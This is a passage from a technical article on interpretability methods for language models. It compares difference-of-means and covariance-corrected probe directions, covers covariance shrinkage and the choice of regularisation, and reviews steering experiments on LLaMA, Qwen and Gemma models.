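The truth direction has β = 0. For the corrected probe, β is the sum of two terms with opposite signs. The confound contributes s/(1 + v), which is smaller than the s in the difference of means, so the correction removes part of the confound. The overlap contributes −ρv/(1 + v), the tilt that cancels interference. If f is independent of the label, there is no confound to remove, and the tilt only moves the probe away from θt. If the confound is strong enough, the benefit of removing part of it outweighs the tilt.

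With ρ = 0.5 and v = 9, the correction moves the direction away from the concept when s is between −0.5 and about 0.63, and towards it otherwise. At s = 0.63, the class averages of f are only about 0.4 within-class standard deviations apart, so even a fairly weak confound is enough to make the correction worthwhile. (At s = −0.5 the difference of means is perpendicular to θf, and the correction does nothing.)

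But the protection depends on v. The table keeps the confound at s = 1, where the difference of means is always 30° from θt, and changes only how much f varies within each class.

| Within-class variance of f | Corrected direction | Angle from θt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θt + θf | 30° | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | θt + 0.86θf | 28° | 0.991 |
| 1 | θt + 0.25θf | 11° | 0.974 |
| 2 | θt | 0° | 0.958 |
| 9 | θt − 0.35θf | 20° | 0.919 |

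If f is constant within each class, it contributes nothing to Σ, so the correction does not reduce the confound. This would happen if, for example, every true training statement contained a certain word and no false one did. At a variance of 2, the two terms cancel and the corrected direction happens to equal θt, but nobody could arrange this without already knowing θt.

A confound that never varies within a class predicts the label very well, so the AUROC is highest in the top row, where the correction gives no protection against the confound. The AUROC therefore does not reveal this failure, and testing on held-out statements from the same dataset would give the same high value.

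Confounds close to this extreme occur in practice. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.95 between f and the label. Marks and Tegmark found the same correlation between the truth of their statements about Spanish words and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. For their statements about cities, it was 0.85. The angles in the table also depend on the noise variance, so they are not estimates for LLaMA, but a confound this strongly correlated with the label varies little within each class, so using the covariance does little to correct for it.

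### Why labelled activations cannot reveal the truth direction

The example with the confound has a second interpretation. Suppose that truth lies along θt + θf, with a somewhat larger effect on the activations, and that f is independent of the label. The class means and covariance would be the same as before, and for Gaussian classes these determine the distributions. Under this interpretation, the difference of means points exactly along the truth direction, and the correction moves the probe away from it.

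However many statements the clouds contain, analysing them cannot show which of the two accounts is correct. Haufe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about brain recordings, which alone do not show whether two processes are correlated because the brain activates them together or because the experimenter's stimuli happened to coincide. To tell whether the correction has moved a probe towards the concept or away from it, one therefore has to know how the training examples were chosen.

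Changing the training examples can help where correcting the direction algebraically cannot. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements together with their negations. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the words are closely associated but the statement is false, so association predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other. Adding an equal number of statements with f = −y + variation to the data in the table's variance-0.1 row makes the class averages of f equal. The difference of means, which was 30° from θt, then matches it exactly. The within-class variance of f rises to 1.1 because each class now contains both high and low values. The corrected direction improves from 28° to 15° away from θt, but it overshoots because f is now an independent feature and the correction tilts away from it.

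With real negations, an equal mixture would cancel only part of the confound, because the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for the negated statements about cities and 0.85 for the originals.

### From a probe's weights back to the difference of means

Multiplying the corrected direction by Σ gives back the difference of means, and Haufe and colleagues prove a more general result that applies to any linear probe. They ask which vector a best describes how the probe's score s = wᵀx appears in the data, in the model

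x = as + remainder,

where x and s have mean zero and the remainder is uncorrelated with the score. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives Cov(x, s) = a·Var(s), and since Cov(x, s) = Σ_total w,

a = Σ_total w / Var(s).

The vector a is the probe's pattern, and w is its filter. Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one activation coordinate on the probe's score. For the corrected direction, Σ_total w is a multiple of Δμ, so the pattern is the difference of means up to scale.

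In the example with an independent feature, the filter θt − 0.45θf has the pattern θt, as desired. In the example with a confound, the filter θt − 0.35θf has the pattern θt + θf. Converting weights into a pattern therefore undoes the cancellation of interference and restores the confound along with the concept. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no method they discuss can disentangle correlated components. They still prefer patterns for interpretation because a filter can also give large weights to channels unrelated to the signal.

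They demonstrated the difference in simulations with 64 channels, in which a distractor six times as strong as the signal overlapped with it in some channels. The weights of unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. An L2 penalty raised this to 0.76, as expected, because it pulls the weights towards the difference of means. Converting the filters to patterns gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. In repeated runs, all the filters consistently gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained no signal, so a significance test would not have exposed the problem.

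Image-recognition networks allow a more direct check, because researchers can add a concept to a picture and record how the activations change. The true change is rarely known for a dataset of true and false statements. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) used this check on timestamps in photographs of skin lesions, the brightness of X-rays, and body parts of synthetic birds. It compared the weights of a support vector machine with the pattern, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference of means. The difference of means was closer to the true change in activations for all three concepts and in all 13 convolutional layers of the network, but the classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The example with an independent feature showed the same trade-off, and these results confirm it in real networks.

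In language models, a probe's filter weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models, but this is close to an algebraic identity and so is little evidence about the models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73° and 77°, which shows that the models' covariance is far from spherical. The weights also depended more on the training questions than the difference of means did. Among five versions of each probe, trained on different subsets, the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 or 0.84 for the weights, depending on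 the model, and 0.99 for the difference of means.

Shuffling the data is another way to remove correlations, and neuroscientists sometimes use it. Within each class, they permute the values of each coordinate separately across examples, which preserves the means, and then fit a linear classifier. With ample data, a least-squares fit returns Δμ with each entry divided by that coordinate's variance, rather than Δμ itself, so the result depends on the choice of axes. If one axis lies along θf, the coordinates in the example are already uncorrelated within each class, so shuffling changes nothing and the fit returns the corrected direction.

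### How far apart the two directions can be

Tamang and colleagues derive the bound on the angle between Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ from an inequality due to Kantorovich. In terms of r, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance (the condition number of Σ), the bound is

cos(angle) ≥ 2√r/(1 + r).

The proof is short. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹, so that M/m = r. Every eigenvalue α satisfies (α − m)(M − α) ≥ 0, or equivalently α² + mM ≤ (m + M)α. Now average over the eigenvalues, weighting each by the share of Δμ's squared length that lies along its axis, and write E for this average:

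E[α²] + mM ≤ (m + M)E[α].

The left-hand side is at least 2√(mM·E[α²]), because the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. The cosine of the angle is E[α]/√E[α²], so it is at least 2√(mM)/(m + M), which equals 2√r/(1 + r).

In the examples r is 10, so the correction can turn Δμ by at most 55°. It turns Δμ by 27° with the independent feature and by 50° with the confound, because it then moves the direction from one side of θt to the other. The turn is largest when Δμ lies in the plane of the axes with the most and the least variance, and its component along the first is √r times its component along the second. For r = 10, Δμ is then only 18° from θf, so the correction turns a direction most when the difference of means already points nearly along the main source of interference. If Δμ is exactly parallel or perpendicular to θf, the correction does not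 turn it.

Tamang and colleagues say that their theorem concerns only the angle, and a large angle does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. In their simulations with Gaussian classes, the gain was zero at r = 1 and grew with r at first. It then levelled off, and it fell at very large r, where their estimates of the low-variance directions became unreliable.

The inequality holds for any vector and any covariance matrix, so the cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern also gives a lower bound on the ratio of the largest variance of the activations to the smallest. A cosine of 0.30 requires a ratio of at least about 40, and a cosine of 0.23 requires at least about 70. These bounds are for the typical probes in Llama and Qwen, and the true ratios may be much higher.

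## Estimating and inverting the covariance in thousands of dimensions

The calculations so far treat Σ as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from labelled activations, usually with fewer examples than dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker estimated truth directions from 2,944 answers and sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews, using Llama activations with 4,096 entries each. In *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, Jiang, So and colleagues (2025) had fewer than ten answers per question, also in 4,096 dimensions, so they assumed that all questions share one covariance and pooled the answers to estimate it.

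### Why the estimate has no inverse

The estimated within-class covariance Σ̂ is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)ᵀ over all n examples, divided by n − 2, where x̄ᵢ is the average activation of the class that xᵢ belongs to. The deviations within each class sum to zero, so at most n − 2 of them are linearly independent. Along any direction perpendicular to all of them, training examples of the same class do not differ, so the estimated variance is zero. With 1,000 reviews and 4,096 dimensions, this happens in at least 3,098 dimensions, and inverting Σ̂ would mean dividing by these zeros. The zeros come from the small sample, and new reviews would vary along these directions.

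With more examples than dimensions, Σ̂ has an inverse, but it can still be far from the true covariance. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and d and n are both large, the variances along the axes of Σ̂ range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². The range is 0.47 to 1.73 with ten examples per dimension, 0.09 to 2.91 with two, and 0.002 to 3.8 with 1.1. In the last case, the inverse multiplies one component of Δμ by about 460 when the correct factor is 1.

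### How inversion magnifies small errors

Let u₁, u₂, … be the axes of the covariance ellipsoid and e₁, e₂, … the variances along them. The corrected direction is the sum of the terms

(uₖᵀΔμ / eₖ) uₖ,

so an error in a component of Δμ matters most where the variance is small.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 4 and 0.04, and the true difference of means is (2, 0). The corrected direction is then (0.5, 0), with an AUROC of 0.76. With 200 true and 200 false statements, the standard error of the second entry of Δμ is 0.02, so an estimate of (2, 0.02) would not be unusual. This error turns the difference of means by less than one degree, but it turns the corrected direction by 45 degrees, to (0.5, 0.5). The AUROC is still 0.76 because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the score much.

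Suppose the estimated variance of the second coordinate is also wrong, at 0.0004 instead of 0.04. The weights become (0.5, 50), the second coordinate dominates the score, and the AUROC drops to 0.53. A variance estimated from four hundred statements would never be this far off for a given coordinate. But in thousands of dimensions there are always some combinations of coordinates along which the sample happens to vary very little, and inversion gives these combinations the largest weights.

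### Five remedies

The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse keeps the terms with eₖ > 0 and drops the rest. This assumes that directions without variation in the training sample contain nothing useful. Among the remaining directions, it gives the most weight to those with the smallest estimated variance, which are the least reliable.

A ridge term replaces Σ̂ with Σ̂ + λI, so each component of Δμ is divided by eₖ + λ. Directions with variance far above λ get nearly the full correction, and those with variance far below λ are all divided by about λ. This assumes that differences between very small estimated variances are mostly noise. An L2 penalty on least squares or logistic regression has the same effect on the direction, as derived earlier.

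A given λ means different things in different models, because activation scales differ so much. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measure λ in units of

τ = tr(Σ̂)/d,

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. Up to a constant factor,

Σ̂ + λI = (1 − γ)Σ̂ + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ).

The ridge term mixes the estimated covariance with a spherical one of the same total variance, and the two have equal weight at λ = τ. But τ is an average, so a few directions of very large variance can raise it well above the variance in a typical direction. When that happens, the covariance correction at λ = τ acts mainly on those few directions.

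Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage uses the same mixture and computes γ from the training data. It aims to minimise the expected squared distance between the mixture and the true covariance, summed over all matrix entries. If τ is treated as fixed, the best γ is

γ = E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖² / E‖Σ̂ − τI‖²,

the share of the estimate's squared distance from the sphere that comes from sampling error. The resulting direction belongs to the ridge family, with λ = γτ/(1 − γ). As Shen and Dong point out, this criterion concerns the accuracy of the covariance and not of the classifier. In their test on 1,080 short business descriptions with 856 features and nine classes, LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage had an error rate of 21.4%, compared with 14.0% without it. Jiang and colleagues shrink towards the diagonal of Σ̂ instead of a sphere, which keeps the separate variance of each coordinate.

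A diagonal covariance, as in naive Bayes, gives coordinate j the weight Δμⱼ/σ̂ⱼ², where σ̂ⱼ² is its estimated variance. This weighting favours coordinates with low variance and is exact if the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class. If their variances are also equal, it reduces to the difference of means. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) treats the large-λ end of the ridge family as a diagonal rule with variances known to be equal.

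Projecting onto the leading principal components keeps only the terms with the largest eₖ. This avoids the unreliable small variances, but it assumes that the classes differ along high-variance directions, and the correction often gains most from low-variance ones. In the two-dimensional example from the background section, keeping only the long axis of the ellipses gives an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the plain difference of means.

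The number of components also has to be well below the number of training examples. On gene-expression data from 72 leukemia patients, Shen and Dong kept the 64 components that explained 99% of the variance. Fivefold cross-validation left only about 58 patients for training, fewer than the number of components, so Σ̂ was still singular. Plain LDA had an error rate of 43.9%, compared with 12.8% for LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

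### What remains as λ goes to zero

The ridge direction tends to the corrected direction as λ shrinks only if Σ̂ has an inverse. To find the limit when it has none, split Δμ into a part inside the span of the within-class deviations and a remainder r perpendicular to all of them. Multiplying the ridge direction by λ, which changes only its length, gives r plus the sum of the terms

λ/(eₖ + λ) · (uₖᵀΔμ) uₖ, over the axes with eₖ > 0.

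Every fraction λ/(eₖ + λ) goes to zero, leaving only r. Sadeghi and Becker, who give this derivation, stress that the limit is not Fisher's discriminant.

Suppose a tiny dataset has two true statements that deviate from their mean by ±(1, 0, 0) and two false statements that deviate from theirs by ±(0, 1, 0), and Δμ is (2, 1, 0.1). Then Σ̂ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0.

| Method | Direction, up to length |
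|---|---|
| Difference of means (λ → ∞) | (2, 1, 0.1) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.1) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | (0.2, 0.1, 1) |
| Ridge, λ → 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Pseudoinverse | (2, 1, 0) |

The limit doesn't depend on the sizes of the nonzero variances. Replacing the entries 1 and 1 with 5 and 50 would leave it unchanged, whereas Fisher's discriminant is meant to account for such differences. Along r, all true training statements get one score and all false ones another, so the training AUROC is 1. If the training points are in general position, this would happen even with random labels, so the perfect score is not evidence that the direction is a usable probe, although it may be one.

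The pseudoinverse direction is perpendicular to r, since it uses only the part of Δμ that drops out in the limit. Using the pseudoinverse of the total covariance instead gives r again, because the total covariance also includes variation along Δμ. The within-class and total covariances give the same direction when Σ̂ is invertible, but otherwise the choice between them can turn the probe by 90 degrees, and papers may not report which one they use. Adding a tiny λ for numerical stability also matters, because it gives approximately r rather than the pseudoinverse direction.

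### Bickel and Levina on ignoring correlations

Bickel and Levina (2004) gave the best-known argument for the diagonal rule. According to the restatement of their theorem in *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013), the error rate of LDA with the pseudoinverse tends to ½, no better than guessing, as d/n grows without bound. The pseudoinverse direction lies in the span of n − 2 deviations. If the covariance is spherical, that span contains on average only a fraction (n − 2)/d of the squared length of Δμ. The diagonal rule uses every coordinate, and according to *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021), Bickel and Levina concluded that it typically outperforms LDA with the pseudoinverse.

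Ignoring correlations can reduce accuracy, and more data cannot recover the loss. According to *An Empirical Bayes Approach for High Dimensional Classification* (2017), the loss is small if the correlation matrix is well conditioned. Kantorovich's inequality, which bounded the angle between Δμ and the corrected direction, also bounds this loss. If r is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, the diagonal rule keeps at least 2√r/(1 + r) of the separation D. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (Fan, Feng and Tong, 2010) gives an example with known covariance in which Fisher's discriminant has an error rate of 6.7% and the diagonal rule 30.9%. The diagonal rule keeps only a third of D in this example, so r must be at least 34. The paper also shows that the two rules perform equally well only if the difference of means, after standardising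 each coordinate, is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix.

For activations, the theorem is a good argument against the pseudoinverse but a weak one against correcting for covariance. Its proof relies on the low rank of the pseudoinverse, as *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* notes, so the theorem does not cover ridge or shrinkage estimates. The Llama and Qwen probes discussed above also imply that the activations form very elongated clouds. Standardising the coordinates removes little of this elongation if the directions of high variance do not line up with the axes.

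The diagonal rule can also fail in high dimensions, because small errors in thousands of estimated means add up. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) describes a remedy that first discards coordinates on which the classes hardly differ. This suits gene data, where most genes may be unrelated to the disease, better than the residual stream, where a concept's direction can involve every coordinate.

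### How much each direction varies between samples

With n/2 examples per class, the difference of means has a sampling covariance of 4Σ/n. Its total sampling variance is 4tr(Σ)/n, so doubling the data halves it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied directions that separate examples of a concept from random examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, redrew N random ones, with N between 10 and 300, and measured how much the direction changed. They confirmed that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for images, tables, text and image–text models. On tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable of their estimators for a given amount of computing time. They did not test the corrected direction, and they note that stability does not show which direction is best for a task.

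Even if Σ is known exactly, the corrected direction has a sampling covariance of 4Σ⁻¹/n, so most of its error comes from the directions with the smallest variances. In the example with variances 4 and 0.04, with 400 statements, the typical error in the difference of means is 10% of its length, while the typical error in the corrected direction is 100% of its length.

Estimating Σ adds further error. This is easiest to see when the true covariance is the identity, so that both methods aim at the same direction. The cosine between the estimated difference of means and the true one is then about

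D/√(D² + 4d/n).

For LDA with d < n, the cosine is smaller by a further factor of √(1 − d/n). *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) identifies this factor as the only difference between the asymptotic error rates of LDA and naive Bayes in this case. With D = 3 and 200 examples in 100 dimensions, the difference of means is about 25° from the true direction, and the LDA direction is about 50° from it.

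Multiplying D by the cosine gives the probe's separation on new data, which determines its error rate. Shen and Dong simulated this setting with 200 training examples and a best possible error rate of 6.7%, which corresponds to D = 3. The last column of the table comes from the formula and the others from their simulations.

| Dimensions | Plain LDA | Ledoit–Wolf | Naive Bayes | Difference of means (formula) |
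|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.0% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.1% | 8.7% |
| 200 | 43.5% | 11.0% | 14.4% | 10.6% |
| 500 | 31.0% | 15.5% | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| 1,000 | 37.9% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 20.2% |

For plain LDA in 100 dimensions, the formula predicts an error rate of 16.9%, close to the simulated 16.6%. Plain LDA does worst at 200 dimensions, where the number of examples equals the number of dimensions and some estimated variances are barely above zero. Its error falls somewhat at 500 dimensions because the smallest nonzero variance is larger again. Collecting more data can therefore make a probe worse when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In a simulation with correlated coordinates and 200 dimensions, the error rate of plain LDA rose from 12.8% with 50 examples to 15.3% with 100.

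The table makes Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage look better than it would in general, because the true covariance is exactly the spherical one it shrinks towards. When the coordinates were correlated, naive Bayes had a lower error rate than Ledoit–Wolf at every sample size, with 6.9% against 8.2% at 1,000 examples. Since 6.9% is almost the lowest possible error rate, correlations evidently mattered little for the difference of means that Shen and Dong chose.

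### Shrinkage on language-model data

In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested shrinkage on probe scores from language models. They trained a logistic probe at every layer, which gave each statement between 28 and 64 scores, and then combined the scores into one. The simplest rule averages them with equal weights. Fisher's rule computes weights from the class means and the covariance of the scores. They tried 21 degrees of shrinkage between Fisher's weights and the difference of the mean scores, from α = 0 to α = 1, where α plays the role of γ above. They used six models and three datasets of true and false statements, which gave 18 conditions.

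With all the training data, Fisher's weights and the simple average differed by at most 0.72 AUROC points (hundredths of AUROC). Guo and colleagues then re-estimated the weights from one sixteenth of the data, leaving the layer probes unchanged. Without shrinkage, Fisher's weights scored below the simple average in all 18 conditions, by 0.2 to 9.2 points. The largest loss was for the 64-layer model on a dataset with only about 75 examples left in the smaller class. With shrinkage at the best α, Fisher's weights matched the average or beat it by up to 0.58 points. The best α ranged from 0.15 to 1 with all the data and from 0.55 to 1 with one sixteenth, so smaller samples generally needed more shrinkage.

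These figures are a best case, because Guo and colleagues picked α on the same held-out data they used to report the AUROC. The covariance also had at most 64 dimensions, and the scores came from probes that were already good, so simply averaging them was a strong baseline. Raw activations have far more dimensions, which makes shrinkage more necessary, but a well-estimated correction can also improve results much more.

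The loss was not visible in the training data. As the sample shrank, the apparent advantage in separation of Fisher's weights over the average grew from 2–12% to 12–59%, while their actual performance fell. We therefore have to choose λ using examples that were not used to estimate Σ.

### Choosing λ on held-out data

The following procedure adapts the one Sadeghi and Becker used to compare directions along the ridge family.

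1. Divide the examples into three parts, keeping related ones together. Sadeghi and Becker split their truth data by question, because each question comes with about seven answers.
2. On the first part, compute Δμ, Σ̂ and τ. A single eigendecomposition of Σ̂ gives the directions for all values of λ.
3. Try 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, each about three times the one before, and add Δμ itself as the end point.
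4. Measure the AUROC of each direction on the second part. Resample whole questions with replacement many times to find the standard error of each direction's gap to the best one, and keep every direction whose gap is within one standard error. In one run with truth data and Llama, the AUROC was 0.960 at λ = τ and 0.0065 lower at 10τ. The standard error of that gap was 0.0023, so 10τ dropped out.
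5. Among the directions that remain, take the one with the largest λ. The data cannot distinguish it from the best, and it depends least on the small variances that the sample estimates poorly.
6. Report the AUROC on the third part, since the winner among 14 candidates looks slightly too good on the data that selected it.

This procedure selects a λ for reading the concept. To find a steering direction, step 4 needs to measure the model's behaviour, which usually leads to a larger λ.

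## Which direction changes the model's behaviour

Choosing λ by AUROC gives a good detector, but measuring how a direction changes the model's behaviour requires an intervention. In the best-known such experiment with mass-mean directions, Marks and Tegmark made LLaMA-2 models label false statements as true. Their main result is that the difference of means changes the model's answers more than a logistic probe's weights do.

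### The intervention on LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the activations that affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement true. They gave the model two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and recorded how much more probable TRUE was than FALSE as the next word. Then they replaced a single activation with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true, and repeated this for every token and layer. Replacing activations in three groups changed the answer. One group was at the city's name, and another encoded the model's prediction. The third was at the last word of the statement and its punctuation mark, and the researchers took this group to represent whether the statement is true.

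The main experiment changes the activations in this third group. Each prompt contains two labelled statements about Spanish words, one false and one true, and then another for the model to label. The probe directions come from other datasets, such as the statements about cities. Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones.

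They measured the result with the normalised indirect effect. Let PD₊ and PD₋ be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over true and false statements without any push, and PD* the average over false statements after the push. The false-to-true effect is

(PD* − PD₋) / (PD₊ − PD₋).

A false-to-true effect of 0 means that the push changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The true-to-false effect is defined the same way, with the labels swapped. Each cell in the table lists the false-to-true effect first and the true-to-false effect second.

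| Training data | 13B, logistic | 13B, mass-mean | 70B, logistic | 70B, mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
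| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

With the four factual training sets, the mass-mean direction had about two to six times the effect of the logistic one in the 13B model. In the 70B model, the two effects never differed by more than about a third, and the logistic direction had the larger effect in two of the eight comparisons. Accuracy does not explain the large mass-mean advantage in the 13B model, because all the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

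Marks and Tegmark don't state explicitly which of their two mass-mean formulas they used for the vector, but it was almost certainly the uncorrected Δμ, because they use the covariance only for data from a probe's own training distribution and run every intervention on a different dataset. The table therefore compares Δμ with logistic regression and has no results for Σ⁻¹Δμ.

### A tilted probe gets a shorter push

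Any comparison of directions needs a rule for how far to push along each. Marks and Tegmark chose the length so that, by the probe's own score, the push turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w and a push θ = a·w/‖w‖, this means

wᵀ(μ₀ + θ) = wᵀμ₁, and therefore a = wᵀΔμ/‖w‖ = ‖Δμ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and Δμ. The push is the projection of Δμ onto the probe's direction. A mass-mean probe gets the full length of Δμ, and a tilted probe gets less. Since only a share cos φ of the shorter push points along Δμ, the activation covers a fraction cos²φ of the distance between the class means. At the 63° of the two-dimensional example, the push is 45% as long as Δμ and covers 20% of that distance.

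Suppose, as a rough model, that the answer depends only on movement along Δμ, and does so linearly. The logistic effect is then cos²φ times the mass-mean effect, where φ is the angle between the two directions. One factor of cos φ comes from the difference in direction and the other from the shorter push. For the city probes in the 13B model, the observed ratios of 0.17 and 0.21 imply angles of about 66° and 63°. Marks and Tegmark do not report the angles, but these values are ordinary. The median angles between weights and pattern in the Llama and Qwen probes discussed earlier were 73° and 77°. Under this model, pushes of equal length would have given the logistic direction 41–46% of the mass-mean effect instead of 17–21%.

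The rough model fails for the 70B probes. With probes trained on cities, the logistic push had a true-to-false effect of 0.99, compared with 0.89 for Δμ, although it cannot have been longer than Δμ. Either movement in directions other than Δμ also changes the 70B model's answer, or the full Δμ overshoots. An experiment that tests only one strength per direction cannot distinguish between these explanations.

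### Steering without reading, and reading without steering

The last row of the table uses the "likely" dataset, which consists of nonfactual text that ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one. Probes trained on it classify worse than chance on datasets in which true statements tend to be improbable. Surprisingly, its difference of means still had a false-to-true effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, close to the 0.77 from statements about cities. In the 70B model, the effect was 0.68, more than the 0.58 from cities.

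Marks and Tegmark suggest that the test statements are responsible, but leave the question open. Truth and log probability are closely correlated among the Spanish statements, so pushing the model towards "probable" may have a similar effect to pushing it towards "true". Testing on negated Spanish statements, for which the correlation is −0.89, would help separate the two explanations, but the published interventions use only affirmative ones. The problem also affects the other rows, because either a truth direction or a probability direction could produce a large effect on this test set.

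Within the factual datasets, too, higher probe accuracy did not always come with a larger effect on the model. Adding statements with "smaller" to those with "larger" made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model it cut the false-to-true effect of the mass-mean direction from 0.71 to 0.26.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case, a direction that detects truth well but steers badly. They obtained this general direction by training a probe on many kinds of truth at once, from definitions and facts to honest answers under social pressure. To find directions specific to one kind, they removed the directions shared across kinds and trained new probes on what was left. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus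 that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

Ying and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training mixture. The general direction combines factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on factual questions. The effects are small, and the experiment used the same strength for every direction, without measuring side effects or comparing plain with corrected directions. But it shows that the choice of training statements can reverse the sign of a steering effect, so it is hard to attribute any difference between two studies to the formula for the direction alone.

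### Tuning the strength for each method

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, let each method choose its own strength. They begin with a theorem about pairs of activations, h₊ from a response that shows the desired behaviour and h₋ from one that does not. The constant vector v that minimises

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

is the average difference E[h₊ − h₋], which equals Δμ. This is the familiar fact that the mean minimises squared error. It remains true if we measure distance after whitening, or with any other positive definite weighting of the coordinates, so the covariance has no influence on the answer. However, the theorem is about where the shifted activations land. It leaves open what later layers compute from them, and a vector that brings activations less close to their targets could still change the output more.

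The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility and wealth seeking. All methods intervened at layer 13, with a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 chosen for each on a validation set. The difference of means had the highest accuracy on all seven behaviours, between 62% and 90%, ahead of both vectors from principal component analysis and the weights of a trained classifier. Its lead over the classifier weights ranged from 8 percentage points for corrigibility and wealth seeking to 44 for self-awareness.

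Tuning does not fully remove the length problem. Im and Li scaled the classifier's vector to one standard deviation of the activations along its direction. If a classifier separates two balanced classes well, this is about half the gap between the class means along that direction. The largest multiplier then moves activations by about 1.5 times the projection of Δμ onto that direction, whereas the difference of means could move them by three times the full length of Δμ. A classifier at 70° to Δμ could have moved activations by only about half the length of Δμ, so its best multiplier might have been larger than any tested. The experiment also did not include a covariance-corrected vector, so how far its results apply to Σ⁻¹Δμ depends on how closely the classifier's vector resembles Σ⁻¹Δμ.

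### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker avoid both problems. They test the ridge family from strong correction to none, using the 14 directions listed in the procedure above, and compare directions at strengths that disturb the model equally. They use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and in each model they chose one layer in advance, at about 44% of the depth. Steering replaces an activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length 1.

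The side effect K is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, over 200 Wikipedia sentences. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they agree. For each model and concept, the budget is the K produced by a moderate push along Δμ, which was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (units of natural logarithms). Sadeghi and Becker steered along every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find the effect at this budget. They interpolated in √K because K grows with the square of a small push.

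For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-likelihood of a question's correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer, on held-out questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. For sentiment, the prompt is the first 24 words of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words such as "great" against eight negative ones.

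In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ, the average within-class variance, while steering worked best with directions much closer to Δμ. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. The strongest steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ. Each range of λ in the table covers every direction within one standard error of the best, and effects are given as multiples of the effect of Δμ. The "chosen λ" steered best on one half of the held-out data, and its effect was measured on the other half.

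| Concept and model | Best λ, probing | Best λ, steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at chosen λ | Matched texts: λ = τ | Matched texts: chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
| Truth, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
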